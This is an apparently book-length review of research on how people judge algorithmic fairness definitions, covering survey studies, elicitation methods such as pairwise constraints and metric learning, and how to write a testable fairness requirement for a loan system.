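Each row matches one of the experiment's four definitions, which all require some rate to be equal across groups. Someone who uses demographic parity (the first row) would call algorithm 1 more discriminatory. Someone who compares missed reoffenders or wrong high-risk labels would choose algorithm 2, and someone who compares overall error rates would have no reason to choose either. Because a single answer could be a mistake, each participant judged up to 20 pairs of algorithms. A program selected the pairs to distinguish between the definitions that still fitted the participant's earlier answers.

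Demographic parity was the best match for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, counting only matches in which the program had more than 80% confidence. No other definition matched more than 4% of participants, and the rest did not fit any of the four definitions well.

Demographic parity depends only on the predictions, so a participant who ignored the real outcomes to save time would appear to support it. To reduce the work, the researchers gave 20 people per scenario a menu that showed each disparity already calculated. Demographic parity then matched the responses of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The paper describes both results as majorities, but 9 of 20 is less than half.

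The two algorithms in a pair were always equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy for parity. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered three models with different balances between accuracy and equality. The most accurate was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and the most equal was right for 86% of each. People gave accuracy more weight for skin cancer than for flu. The most equal model was less accurate for women as well as men, which may have discouraged some participants from choosing it. Several participants in the child-welfare sessions had objected to closing a gap that way.

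In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) inferred people's preferences by asking them to rate the fairness of different ways to divide a loan, on a scale from 1 to 9. In the scenario, two applicants each want $50,000, but the loan officer has only $50,000. If their repayment rates are 70% and 40%, the officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, give each of them $25,000, or divide the money in proportion to the rates, about $31,800 and $18,200.

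In the first experiment, 200 people rated the proportional division as fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of repayment rates. In the second, 1,800 people also learned the applicants' race. For every pair, they rated the proportional division as fairer than giving everything to one applicant. They also rated it as fairer than the equal division for every pair except the closest, 55% and 50%.

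Saxena and colleagues take this as support for "calibrated fairness", a definition under which people receive favourable decisions in proportion to their merit. But the proportional division was also the middle option, so some people may have preferred it as a compromise. Real lenders often have to approve or reject a loan outright, and someone who needs $50,000 to start a business may have no use for $18,200. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the outcomes that definitions allow, not the definitions themselves. For example, an equal division is compatible both with treating similar people similarly and with never favouring a worse applicant over a better one, so the researchers could not tell from a high rating which principle a participant held.

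In the second experiment, race also affected participants' judgments, which none of the tested definitions can account for because they all treat race as irrelevant once the repayment rates are known. When the rates were far apart (90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%), participants rated giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate as fairer than dividing it equally only if that applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

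Real models often satisfy one definition of fairness at the expense of another. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people to compare two models for granting bail that posed this trade-off. In one comparison, the first model was 61% accurate for both Black and white defendants, but it wrongly denied bail at a rate of 45% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants. The second wrongly denied bail at a rate of 35% for both groups, but it was 79% accurate for one and 53% accurate for the other. Other comparisons involved the share of defendants granted bail and whether the model used race, for a total of six trade-offs.

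Participants tended to prefer equal rates of wrongful bail denial to equal accuracy, whereas Harrison and colleagues think COMPAS prioritizes equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and every option had some strong supporters. The only model that participants overwhelmingly considered fair granted bail to more Black than white defendants without using race. For most trade-offs, participants preferred a human judge to either model.

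Some participants called a model unbiased but not fair, because it wrongly denied bail to a large share of both groups. A fairness threshold would not address this complaint, since the two groups' rates were equal. An analyst could also limit the rate itself, for example by requiring that the model wrongly deny bail to no more than 15% of either group.

### Which features people accept

Surveys can also cover procedure. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 people in the United States whether a bail program could fairly use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. The table gives some of the answers from the 196 people who took part through Mechanical Turk. The remaining answers in each row were neutral.

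| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most participants rejected five of the ten kinds of information. None of the ten is a protected attribute, so a team that checked only for race and gender would not have removed any of them.

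Participants also rated each kind of information on eight properties, such as its relevance, its reliability, whether it was private and whether a person could change it. A statistical model using only these ratings correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk participants' verdicts, compared with 57% for always guessing "fair", with neutral answers counted as fair. Relevance mattered most. Each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, which would raise an even chance to 71%. The two properties about effects on protected groups had no significant influence.

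Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, particularly about causes. Two people might disagree about whether it is fair to use neighbourhood safety because only one believes that living in a dangerous area makes someone more likely to breach bail. If so, better data could settle part of the dispute. But people might also decide first that a feature is unfair and then call it irrelevant to justify that judgement. In a pilot survey that never mentioned fairness, people gave the features' properties similar ratings. This makes it less likely that the fairness question distorted the ratings, but it can't show which judgement people form first.

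Disagreement about causes also makes it harder to settle on the causal model that Kusner and colleagues' version of counterfactual fairness requires. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and Redmiles (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that political views and personal experience also influenced which features people judged fair. Harrison and colleagues cite a finding by Grgić-Hlača's group that support for using race rose from 17% to 42% when participants learned that it made predictions more accurate.

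### Whether people understand the definitions

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could apply a definition before asking what they thought of it. In the first study, 147 people read a plain-language version of demographic parity and answered nine questions about it. One question was whether the rule always lets a hiring manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). The average score was 6.2 out of 9.

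In a second study, each of 349 people received one of four rules with a diagram. After the researchers dropped questions that gave unreliable results, the average score was 53%. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so guessing could have produced a score almost as high.

Participants in Saha and colleagues' study had the most trouble with the rule that hiring managers must reject the same share of qualified men and qualified women. This is equal opportunity stated in terms of rejections instead of offers. Several participants could not see why a manager would reject qualified people. A version about offers might be easier to follow, but Saha and colleagues did not compare the two.

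People with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. In the second study, participants' confidence did not indicate how well they understood the rule, so interviewers learn little by asking people whether it is clear. Participants who said they mixed their own ideas of fairness with the rule scored lower than those who applied only the rule.

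People who understood a rule better liked it less. The correlation was weak in the second study (0.11), but in the first, people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. Some support for a rule may therefore come from misunderstanding it. An analyst could test comprehension, explain the rule again to people who fail, and report both groups' preferences. This would be better than counting only those who pass, because they would be more educated than the people the system affects.

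### When people accept a difference

People may also judge a gap between groups by what they think caused it. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and two groups each have 100 applicants. In each group, 60 applicants have a 20% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses them. The other 40 are approved, with a 90% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B. About 4 of the loans to group A fail, compared with 16 of the loans to group B. The loans fall far short of predictive parity even though the lender held everyone to the same standard.

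Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Error rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, so they can differ between groups just because the groups contain different mixtures of people. A gap may also come from poor data or unfair treatment, and the metric alone cannot show the cause.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, examined how 85 people respond to such gaps. Participants read about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 to 7 for fairness:

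- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% accuracy for race A and 78% for race B.

The survey's 28 questions varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of training data for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems with equal accuracy. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models differed by ten percentage points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference.

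This is surprising, because the first system in the example would improve detection for race B without making it worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could build the better system.

The cause of the difference in accuracy seemed to matter. Participants rated no system significantly higher when the race with more training data also had the more accurate model, but they usually rated the unequal system significantly higher when the race with less data had the more accurate model. They may have been less willing to excuse a gap if the developers had collected too little data than if one group's cancers seemed harder to detect. A team could therefore require developers to collect more data on the worse-served group if accuracy differs by more than five points, and to measure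 the gap again before release.

The study cannot show how large an acceptable gap is, because every unequal pair differed by ten points. It also tested infra-marginality only indirectly, through the models' accuracy rather than differences in how common cancer was. The researchers recruited mainly people with some technical background. Of the 380 who began the survey, they kept 85 who finished it and passed the checks on attention and consistency.

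A system can also seem unfair even when it treats everyone the same. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had people take a short job interview with a lifelike AI avatar that was male or female and Black or white. The avatar then rejected every participant with a scripted message, so the process satisfied demographic parity. The analysis covers 215 people.

Participants nevertheless gave the outcome lower average fairness ratings when the avatar shared only their race (2.62 on a five-point scale) or only their gender (2.64) than when it shared both (2.92) or neither (2.90). Those who faced an avatar of another race were also more inclined to think that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them (2.19 against 1.82). The effects were small, and theories of group loyalty would not predict the lower ratings for a partial match, so the finding needs to be replicated. The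 study could not test whether rejection itself made the process seem less fair, because no one was accepted. Earlier research that Lau and colleagues cite found that people's fairness judgements depend partly on whether they personally gain or lose.

An engineer who saw only these ratings might start changing the scoring model, although the study didn't have one. Before turning a low fairness rating into a fairness criterion, an analyst should check whether decisions differ between groups. If they don't, the requirement may be about the interface, such as letting applicants choose an interview without an avatar.

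### Why demographic parity won online and lost in person

Demographic parity was the best match for most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants, yet nobody ranked it first when the Glasgow researchers explained eight metrics to people individually. Much of this difference is probably because the two studies offered different options. The favourites in Glasgow were conditional statistical parity, counterfactual fairness and consistency, and Srivastava and colleagues tested none of them. Their figures also didn't include savings or jobs that participants could use to match people. With nothing to match on, conditional statistical parity is the same as demographic parity, so the same person could have supported demographic parity in one study and conditional statistical parity in the other without changing their mind.

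The researchers also asked different questions. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while the Glasgow participants chose what they considered fair. Harrison and colleagues' results show that people can separate discrimination and fairness.

Explanations and time may also have affected people's preferences. The Glasgow participants heard how each metric worked and spent an hour or more on the task, so they had a chance to notice that demographic parity ignores whether applicants can repay. Most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants never heard about the definitions their choices seemed to follow. One asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" With more time to think about that question, some might have moved away from demographic parity.

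The participants also differed. Srivastava and colleagues' were mostly young, and 74% were liberal, while the Glasgow participants were unusually well educated. Education seems unlikely to explain the different results, because in the crime scenario demographic parity matched 79% of people with a degree and 77% of those without. The use of paid online participants cannot explain everything either, since Harrison and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk and found no overwhelming preference.

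Lending differs from predicting crime or cancer because a loan is a benefit that applicants compete for, whereas a cancer prediction is useful only if it is correct. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that both the scenario and the type of chart changed how fair a system seemed to 80 participants.

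Researchers have tested only some of these explanations. Srivastava and colleagues checked the effect of doing the calculations for participants, with mixed results, and compared demographic groups within their sample. Van Berkel and colleagues tested scenarios and charts, but not to explain this disagreement. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared four types of automatically generated explanation, as Binns and colleagues had compared four styles, but both studies explained a model's decisions, not fairness metrics. None of these experiments varied the time allowed or added conditional statistical parity to the options. A researcher could test the options fairly cheaply by showing all participants the same pairs of algorithms and also showing a random half of them each figure's income.

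For now, "people prefer demographic parity" and "people reject demographic parity" are both too broad as conclusions. Even where online studies agree, their findings may not generalize far. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that 23 had collected data only in the United States, and that criminal justice was the most common subject.

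### Whether a majority preference makes a criterion right

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition for a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in that setting. Hosseini (2023), in *The Fairness Fair*, similarly argues that human and societal judgement should determine what counts as a fair solution in collective decisions. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such surveys claim only to describe opinion, yet assume that people judge fairness well enough for their judgement to serve as a standard for the formulas.

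Suppose that 70% of a town's residents would let a lender charge immigrants more because they believe immigrants default more often. They may be wrong about the defaults. If they learned the truth and still wanted the surcharge, they would be prejudiced. Majority support would not make the surcharge fair in either case. Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a rule less tended to object to it less, so the worry about misinformation is not just hypothetical.

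One reply is that people's judgements are evidence to be weighed against general principles. Saxena and colleagues take roughly this position when they call public attitudes a useful input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Most people reject the use of school records in bail decisions, and this judgement deserves some weight because it fits the principle that evidence should be relevant. The surcharge conflicts with the principle that nobody should pay for what others have done, although much of ordinary insurance pricing does too. On this view, surveys are worth doing, but the majority doesn't decide. Someone still has to choose the principles, and that person may share the majority's prejudices.

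Another reply is to count only judgements that people make after reflection, once they understand the metrics and have seen what each would do. This deals well with misinformation, since the residents might drop the surcharge after seeing the default figures. Saxena and colleagues also cite research in which people who reasoned impartially made judgements that favoured the greater good. Most of the surveys described here fall well short of this standard. The median participant in Harrison and colleagues' experiment finished in 14 minutes. But reflection may not produce agreement, as Webb and colleagues' long discussions of university courses showed, and people can remain prejudiced even after long reflection.

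The law can also limit what a majority may choose. If it forbids lenders to discriminate by national origin, they cannot impose the surcharge, however many residents want it. This protects minorities from some of the worst results and gives engineers a clear boundary, but little guidance on what to choose within it. For example, anti-discrimination law did not rule out the five kinds of information that most of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants thought unfair to use. Majorities also help make the laws, and some laws have required discrimination.

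The last reply is that people who must live under a rule have a claim to a say in it even if they are poor judges, just as citizens may vote even if they sometimes vote badly. This is a strong reason to consult the people a system affects and give them some influence over the result. Saxena and colleagues paid each participant 20 cents to rate an imaginary loan, which may be good research but gives no borrower a say. Majority preference can also override the people with the most at stake. About 12% of Srivastava and colleagues' participants were African American, so a criterion that harmed only African Americans could have won the support of everyone else, about 88% of the sample. A company that relies on this reply would have to report affected groups' views separately and let those groups contest the chosen criterion later, since people can choose badly even when they are properly consulted.

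## Computing a fairness criterion from people's judgements

Experts wrote the definitions that those surveys tested. But Binns and colleagues' interviews showed that people may recognise an unfair decision without being able to state the rule it breaks. Some researchers therefore ask people only to judge particular cases, and use a program to compute a criterion from the answers.

### Constraints from pairs of people

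Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, propose showing a judge two people, A and B, and asking which of four statements is right:

- A fair system must give A and B the same outcome.
- It must give A an outcome at least as good as B's.
- It must give B an outcome at least as good as A's.
- It may treat A and B differently, without any constraint.

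They think this kind of judgement comes naturally, and cite the tennis player James Blake as an example. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, Blake wrote that he had said worse to umpires and had not been penalised. He was comparing himself with Williams and judging that she deserved treatment at least as good as his, without defining fairness.

The judge's answers become constraints on p(A) and p(B), the probabilities that the model gives A and B the favourable decision. The first answer requires p(A) = p(B), the second p(A) ≥ p(B), and the third p(B) ≥ p(A). The fourth adds no constraint. These constraints are weaker than what the judge said, because two applicants who each have a 50% chance of a loan count as equally treated even if only one of them gets it.

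A program then looks for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraints. If every constraint had to hold exactly, the only models left might be ones that treat nearly everybody alike, so Jung and colleagues add two allowances. The program ignores any gap up to γ (gamma) for a single pair. Whatever exceeds γ counts as excess, and η (eta) limits the average excess, weighted by the share of judges who asked for each constraint. The program minimises the share of wrong predictions subject to

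p(B) − p(A) ≤ γ + excess(A, B)

whenever some judge wants A treated at least as well as B, and

(sum of share of judges × excess) / (number of ordered pairs shown) ≤ η.

Suppose half the judges want Williams treated at least as well as Blake, and 70% want her treated at least as well as John McEnroe. The umpire lets Williams off 50% of the time, Blake 80% and McEnroe 90%. With γ = 0, the excesses are 0.3 and 0.4. Three players make six ordered pairs, so the average is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.072. The umpire fails if η is 0.07 but passes if it is 0.08, so a limit that sounds strict can allow a gap of 40 percentage points between two people.

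In each round, the program produces a model, then raises the penalties on the constraints that the model breaks. The final system picks at random among these models. Jung and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, its error rate on the training data comes very close to the lowest possible under the constraints. The proof assumes a subroutine that always solves a standard classification problem, but in practice engineers have to use an approximate one. They also prove that with enough people and pairs, accuracy and the average violation will be about the same for new people from the same population. Because this guarantee covers an average, the system may still treat a particular new pair in a way that every judge would reject.

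### When the answers form a circle

Suppose a judge compares three loan applicants and each time favours the one who is better on two of the three features.

| | Income | Savings | Repayment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

The judge says that the lender should treat A at least as well as B, B at least as well as C, and C at least as well as A. With no allowances, p(A) ≥ p(B) ≥ p(C) ≥ p(A), which is possible only if all three probabilities are equal. Jung and colleagues let judgements be inconsistent, so the program would enforce equal treatment, although the judge never asked for it.

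The judge might accept this three-way tie. It is defensible because each applicant beats one rival and loses to the other, and "at least as well" permits equality. But a judge who thought A clearly better than B would object, and could not have said so earlier because none of the four answers requires strictly better treatment. If three judges had each given one answer, the tie might be an outcome none of them wanted.

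The lender could also satisfy all three constraints by refusing everybody, because the answers include no judgement of what anyone deserves. Jung and colleagues intended this, because they distinguish fairness from justice. They cite a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, that police who hit him without provocation had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too.

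The allowances loosen the tie in ways the judge may not expect. With γ = 0.1, the lender could give A a 50% chance, B 60% and C 70%, which reverses two of the three answers. With γ = 0 and η = 0.17, it could approve A and refuse the other two. This breaks only the judgement about C and A, and the average excess of 1/6 is within η. Which judgement the program breaks would depend on the effect on accuracy. An interviewer could instead show the judge that the three answers form a circle and ask whether to change one or keep the tie.

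### What 43 students' answers did to a model

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. Each student saw the age, sex, race and criminal record of the defendants in 50 random pairs, but not whether they had reoffended. The students said only whether the system should treat the two equally, so the experiment did not test the "at least as good" answers. The students' judgements produced 1,432 constraints in total.

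Some students' constraints were much harder to satisfy than others'. For some students, the program could remove most of the violations by making slightly more errors, while for others, removing violations reduced accuracy roughly in proportion. With γ = 0.3, students who set more constraints tended to get less accurate models (a correlation of 0.69). But even among students who set about 16 constraints, the models' error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points.

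Error rates ranged from 32% without constraints to 50% in the worst case. A model predicting that nobody would reoffend would meet every student's constraints and be wrong about only 46% of defendants, so the program apparently failed to find the best model in the hardest cases.

When the researchers pooled all the constraints, a model could be as accurate as an unconstrained one while breaking only about a quarter of them. Enforcing a student's constraints more strictly tended to narrow the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants, though the link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

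The researchers measured these results on the same data they had used to build the models. The students were not affected by COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues present the study as a template for work with people who are, such as prison inmates.

### Learning how similar two people are

Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field, to obtain the distance measure that Dwork and colleagues' definition requires. People find it hard to put a number on similarity, so most of the questions are comparisons such as "Is Ana more like Ben or more like Carl?"

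The program picks one person, say Ana, as a reference point and uses the arbiter's comparisons to sort everyone else by closeness to her. The arbiter then gives a numerical distance at only a few places in the order. The program estimates how far apart two other people are by taking the difference between their distances from Ana. If Ben is 0.2 from Ana and Carl is 0.5, Ben and Carl must be at least 0.3 apart.

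Apart from a small rounding error, this estimate is never too large, so a system that obeys the learned measure also obeys the arbiter's own. But the estimate can be much too small. If Ben and Carl are both 0.3 from Ana, the estimated distance between them is 0, so the system must treat them alike even though they may be 0.6 apart. Adding more reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem.

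Ilvento's proofs assume that there is one arbiter or that all arbiters agree, and that their answers are consistent and don't change. A more relaxed version lets arbiters call a comparison too close to decide. Ilvento did not test the method on people. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) gathered human judgements about predictions of reoffending and used them to compare several ways of learning a fairness metric.

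Newer work makes the assumption of agreement look doubtful. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had ten annotators judge whether the two defendants in a pair were "similarly situated", for 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah fitted a distance measure for each group of defendants to the majority's answers.

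Shah then asked how large a gap in risk scores is acceptable between similar defendants. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs. The gap that a typical respondent would accept half the time was 3.9 percentage points in the Black panel and 6.3 in the white panel. The difference may be due to chance. The Black panel also judged only Black defendants and the white panel only white ones, so the study could not separate the effect of the respondents' race from that of the defendants' race.

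Shah then trained models to respect these limits. The gap was too large in 3% of similar pairs, compared with 22% for a model trained on a ten-point limit, and accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 68.1%. The models used somewhat different features from those the annotators saw, so the figures measure compliance with a formula more than with the annotators' judgements.

Shah got an even better result with a trivial change, moving every score towards 50% until it was a tenth as far away as before. No gap in the test was then too large. Accuracy stayed at 68.1% because no score crossed 50%, so every defendant kept the same label. But the scores became much less informative. A team that limits gaps between scores therefore also needs a criterion for the decisions.

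### Weighing errors against gaps between groups

A judge can also compare whole systems. In metric elicitation, a program infers how much someone cares about different kinds of error from a series of such choices. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend this to group fairness. They assume that the judge prefers the system with the lower cost, where

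cost = (1 − λ) × weighted error rates + λ × weighted gaps between groups' error rates.

λ (lambda) runs from 0, for someone who cares only about errors, to 1, for someone who cares only about gaps between groups. The program first offers systems without gaps, so the person's choices reveal the weights they put on the errors. It then finds the weights on the gaps and finally λ.

In an example with one kind of error, system 1 has an error rate of 15% and a gap of 12 percentage points, while system 2 has an error rate of 17% and a gap of 6 points. A judge who prefers system 2 accepts two more points of error to reduce the gap by six points, so λ must be above 0.25. If the same judge prefers system 1 to a third system with an error rate of 23% and a gap of 4 points, λ must be below 0.5. Further choices narrow this range.

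Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on randomly generated formulas that stood in for judges, and recovered them closely. The procedure therefore works for somebody whose preferences follow such a formula, but people's preferences may not. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a preliminary study with ten people. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) reports that for nine of ten participants, the inferred formula matched more than 85% of 15 later choices. This is encouraging, though some of the choices may have been easy. Both studies inferred how people weigh different kinds of error, but neither included a term for gaps between groups.

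### Degrees of unfairness

The methods so far require people to choose, but a person may think a result is only somewhat unfair. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Stakeholders' beliefs set E, the degree to which the outcomes are discriminatory, and S, the degree to which group membership applies. In the strictest version, bias is the degree to which both hold. Stakeholders' answer to a question about how doubts add up determines the rule for combining S and E. The table uses S = 0.6 and E = 0.7.

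| Logic | Rule for combining S and E | Bias | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Take the smaller | 0.6 | 0 |
| Product | Multiply | 0.42 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | Add and subtract 1 (minimum 0) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The same beliefs can make a system completely unfair or mostly fair, depending on the logic used. In Gödel and product logic, any bias reduces fairness to 0.

Łukasiewicz logic also gives a reason for choosing a particular fairness threshold, since bias is 0 whenever E is at most 1 − S. If E is the gap in approval rates and S is 0.9, a gap of up to ten percentage points counts as fair. But the threshold depends on what S means. In an example using Gödel logic, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos set S to the group's share of the population, 5%. In Łukasiewicz logic, the same choice would count a gap of up to 95 points as fair, and smaller minorities would get less protection.

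For that example, the researchers made up five hiring outcomes and a stakeholder discrimination rating for each, then trained a small neural network to reproduce the ratings. After they added a clause about business necessity, the formula rated a system with a discrimination score of 0.19 as perfectly fair. They present this as a warning to examine such definitions critically, and leave collecting real stakeholder answers to future work.

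### What the answers leave out

An engineer can use a constraint or a set of weights immediately, whereas themes from interviews need several more steps. A food-donation charity has built a working system from people's pairwise choices. But when people give only an answer, the engineer doesn't learn their reason for it.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, show how much fairness judgements alone can hide. They gave 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk, and asked whether the difference was fair. Some people also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Between 54% and 58% of the answers were "fair" whichever features people saw, with no significant differences, so from the answers alone, age did not seem to matter.

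The written reasons suggest otherwise. In 62% of the 66 reasons that mentioned age, participants used it to defend the different labels, mostly arguing that a younger person is more likely to offend again. In another 17%, they used age to object to the labels, often arguing that an older person had had time to reform. Giving reasons was optional, so these shares may not represent everyone. Still, an analyst with only the answers would not know that age could count for or against the different labels. In more than half the answers, participants also accepted different labels for people the researchers had selected as similar, which suggests that many participants did not share the researchers' idea of similarity.

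These methods also treat a judgement as settled once someone has given it, although people can change their minds within a single session, as some did in *I think this is fair*. Shah calculates how much more a system may have to change its scores if it acts before people have made up their minds. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under one standard, the gap between the first two people and the gap between the last two may be at most 1/6. Under another, this limit applies only to the gap between the middle two. A system can meet either standard by changing each score by at most 1/12, but if it doesn't yet know which one people will choose, it must meet both, which requires changing some scores by at least 1/4.

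The results also depend on which pairs people see. Jung and colleagues' data contained 5,829 defendants, who form about 17 million pairs, and the students judged at most 2,150 of those pairs. Random pairs rarely differ only in race, so an analyst who wants to know whether race matters has to construct such pairs. The results also depend on what people see about each person in a pair. Ilvento gives the example of a college applicant who took a year away from school, which could be because the applicant was ill or because the school had suspended them, and the reason changes what the absence means. People choosing between fixed answers have to guess the reason, whereas in an interview they could ask.

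An analyst could combine the two approaches by collecting pairwise answers first, then using the program to find the answers that form a circle and those that reduce accuracy the most, and interviewing people about them. In the students' case, the answers that reduce accuracy the most might be about a quarter of the constraints, few enough to discuss with the people who set them.

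## Writing a requirement that can be tested, and what software teams do

A software team has to turn the views people express, whether in interviews or by judging pairs, into a requirement it can test. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a requirement that is too vague to test: software for approving loans should treat people fairly, whatever their "financial background". Fair treatment could mean equal approval rates, equal error rates or something else. Financial background could include income, employment history or address, and any of these may be a proxy for a protected attribute. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop the lender from asking whether an applicant can afford the loan.

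According to Ramadan and colleagues, a well-specified requirement identifies at least four things: the people it protects, the protected attributes, the features the system may use even if one group does worse as a result, and the definition of fairness. Eyesight is one such feature, since an authority may refuse to let blind people take a driving test. A tester also needs a threshold, data and a reviewer who can act on the result.

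### Seven choices for a loan system

Suppose an American lender starts from the vague sentence and interviews applicants. Several who receive public assistance, such as welfare, say the lender refuses them although they have never missed a payment and could afford the instalments. The analyst then settles seven things in order.

| Choice | Answer in this example | What interviews can inform | What law or statistics constrains |
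|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People to compare | Applicants on public assistance and all others | Who feels worse treated | US law forbids lenders to discriminate against people for receiving public assistance |
| 2. Decision | The software's recommendation and the final approval | Whether people object to refusals, interest rates or delays | A rare decision gives too few cases to test |
| 3. Conditions | Loans up to $10,000, no missed payment in two years, instalments of at most 10% of income | Which facts people accept as good reasons | Each condition leaves fewer people to compare |
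| 4. Metric | Gap in approval rates (conditional statistical parity) | Which comparison matches the complaint | Some metrics need facts the lender cannot observe |
| 5. Threshold | Ten percentage points | How large a gap people would accept | A small sample cannot confirm a small gap |
| 6. Data | All applications from the past 12 months | Whom the records leave out | Privacy law can limit what the lender records |
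| 7. Reviewer | An outside auditor who also reports to a panel of applicants | Whom applicants trust | Some laws require audits, as New York City's does for hiring software |

The finished requirement might read: "This requirement covers applicants for loans of up to $10,000 who have missed no payments in two years and whose instalments would take at most 10% of their income. In this group, the approval rate for people on public assistance must be no more than ten percentage points below the rate for others. This limit applies to both the software's recommendations and the final decisions. An outside auditor checks compliance every year, and if the limit is not met, the lender stops automatic refusals in this group."

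The second choice depends on what people were complaining about. If they had objected to interest rates, the lender could approve them all at twice the usual rate and still meet this requirement. Other software can also influence the decision. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that may lawfully use nationality and place of birth to score the risk of money laundering. If the bank passes that score to the program that sets credit limits, nationality affects those limits even though that program never receives it.

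The analyst should check the conditions in a requirement most carefully, because a lender can remove a gap by adding a condition. Suppose 300 applicants on public assistance meet the conditions and the lender approves 150 of them (50%), compared with 65% of the 3,000 others who meet them. This 15-point gap violates the requirement. The lender then proposes a further condition, three years in the same job. Only 60 of the 300 meet it, and the lender has approved 39 of those (65%). If the rate for the others stays at 65%, the gap disappears, although the lender has approved no additional loans. The analyst should therefore ask the interviewees whether three years in a job is a good reason to treat people differently.

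The lender can't fully check for equal opportunity because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, though this measure may seem closer to the complaint, which is about people who would repay. As a substitute that it can check, the lender can match applicants on their payment record and the size of the instalments.

Legal requirements can conflict on the sixth choice. Ramadan and colleagues point out that European Union law calls for bias audits of high-risk AI systems, while data protection law mostly prohibits processing the sensitive personal data that such an audit may need.

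### Whether the metric measures what people meant

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the social science concept of construct validity to this problem. A construct is something people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe, such as socioeconomic status, the risk of reoffending or fairness. Construct validity is the extent to which measurements capture the construct. For a fairness requirement, that means the extent to which the metric measures what people meant.

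Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The lender's analyst could use them to examine whether receiving public assistance is a good measure of a poor financial background.

- Face validity: do the results look plausible? They would not if many recipients turned out to own several houses.
- Content validity: does the measure cover everything relevant? It leaves out low-paid workers who receive no assistance.
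- Convergent validity: does it broadly agree with established measures of the same thing, such as one that combines income, wealth and education?
- Discriminant validity: does it capture something else by accident? If nearly all recipients in the data were over 65, the test would partly measure treatment by age.
- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that are not part of it, such as having no savings?
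- Hypothesis validity: does it support well-founded expectations, for example that people with a poorer background have worse health?
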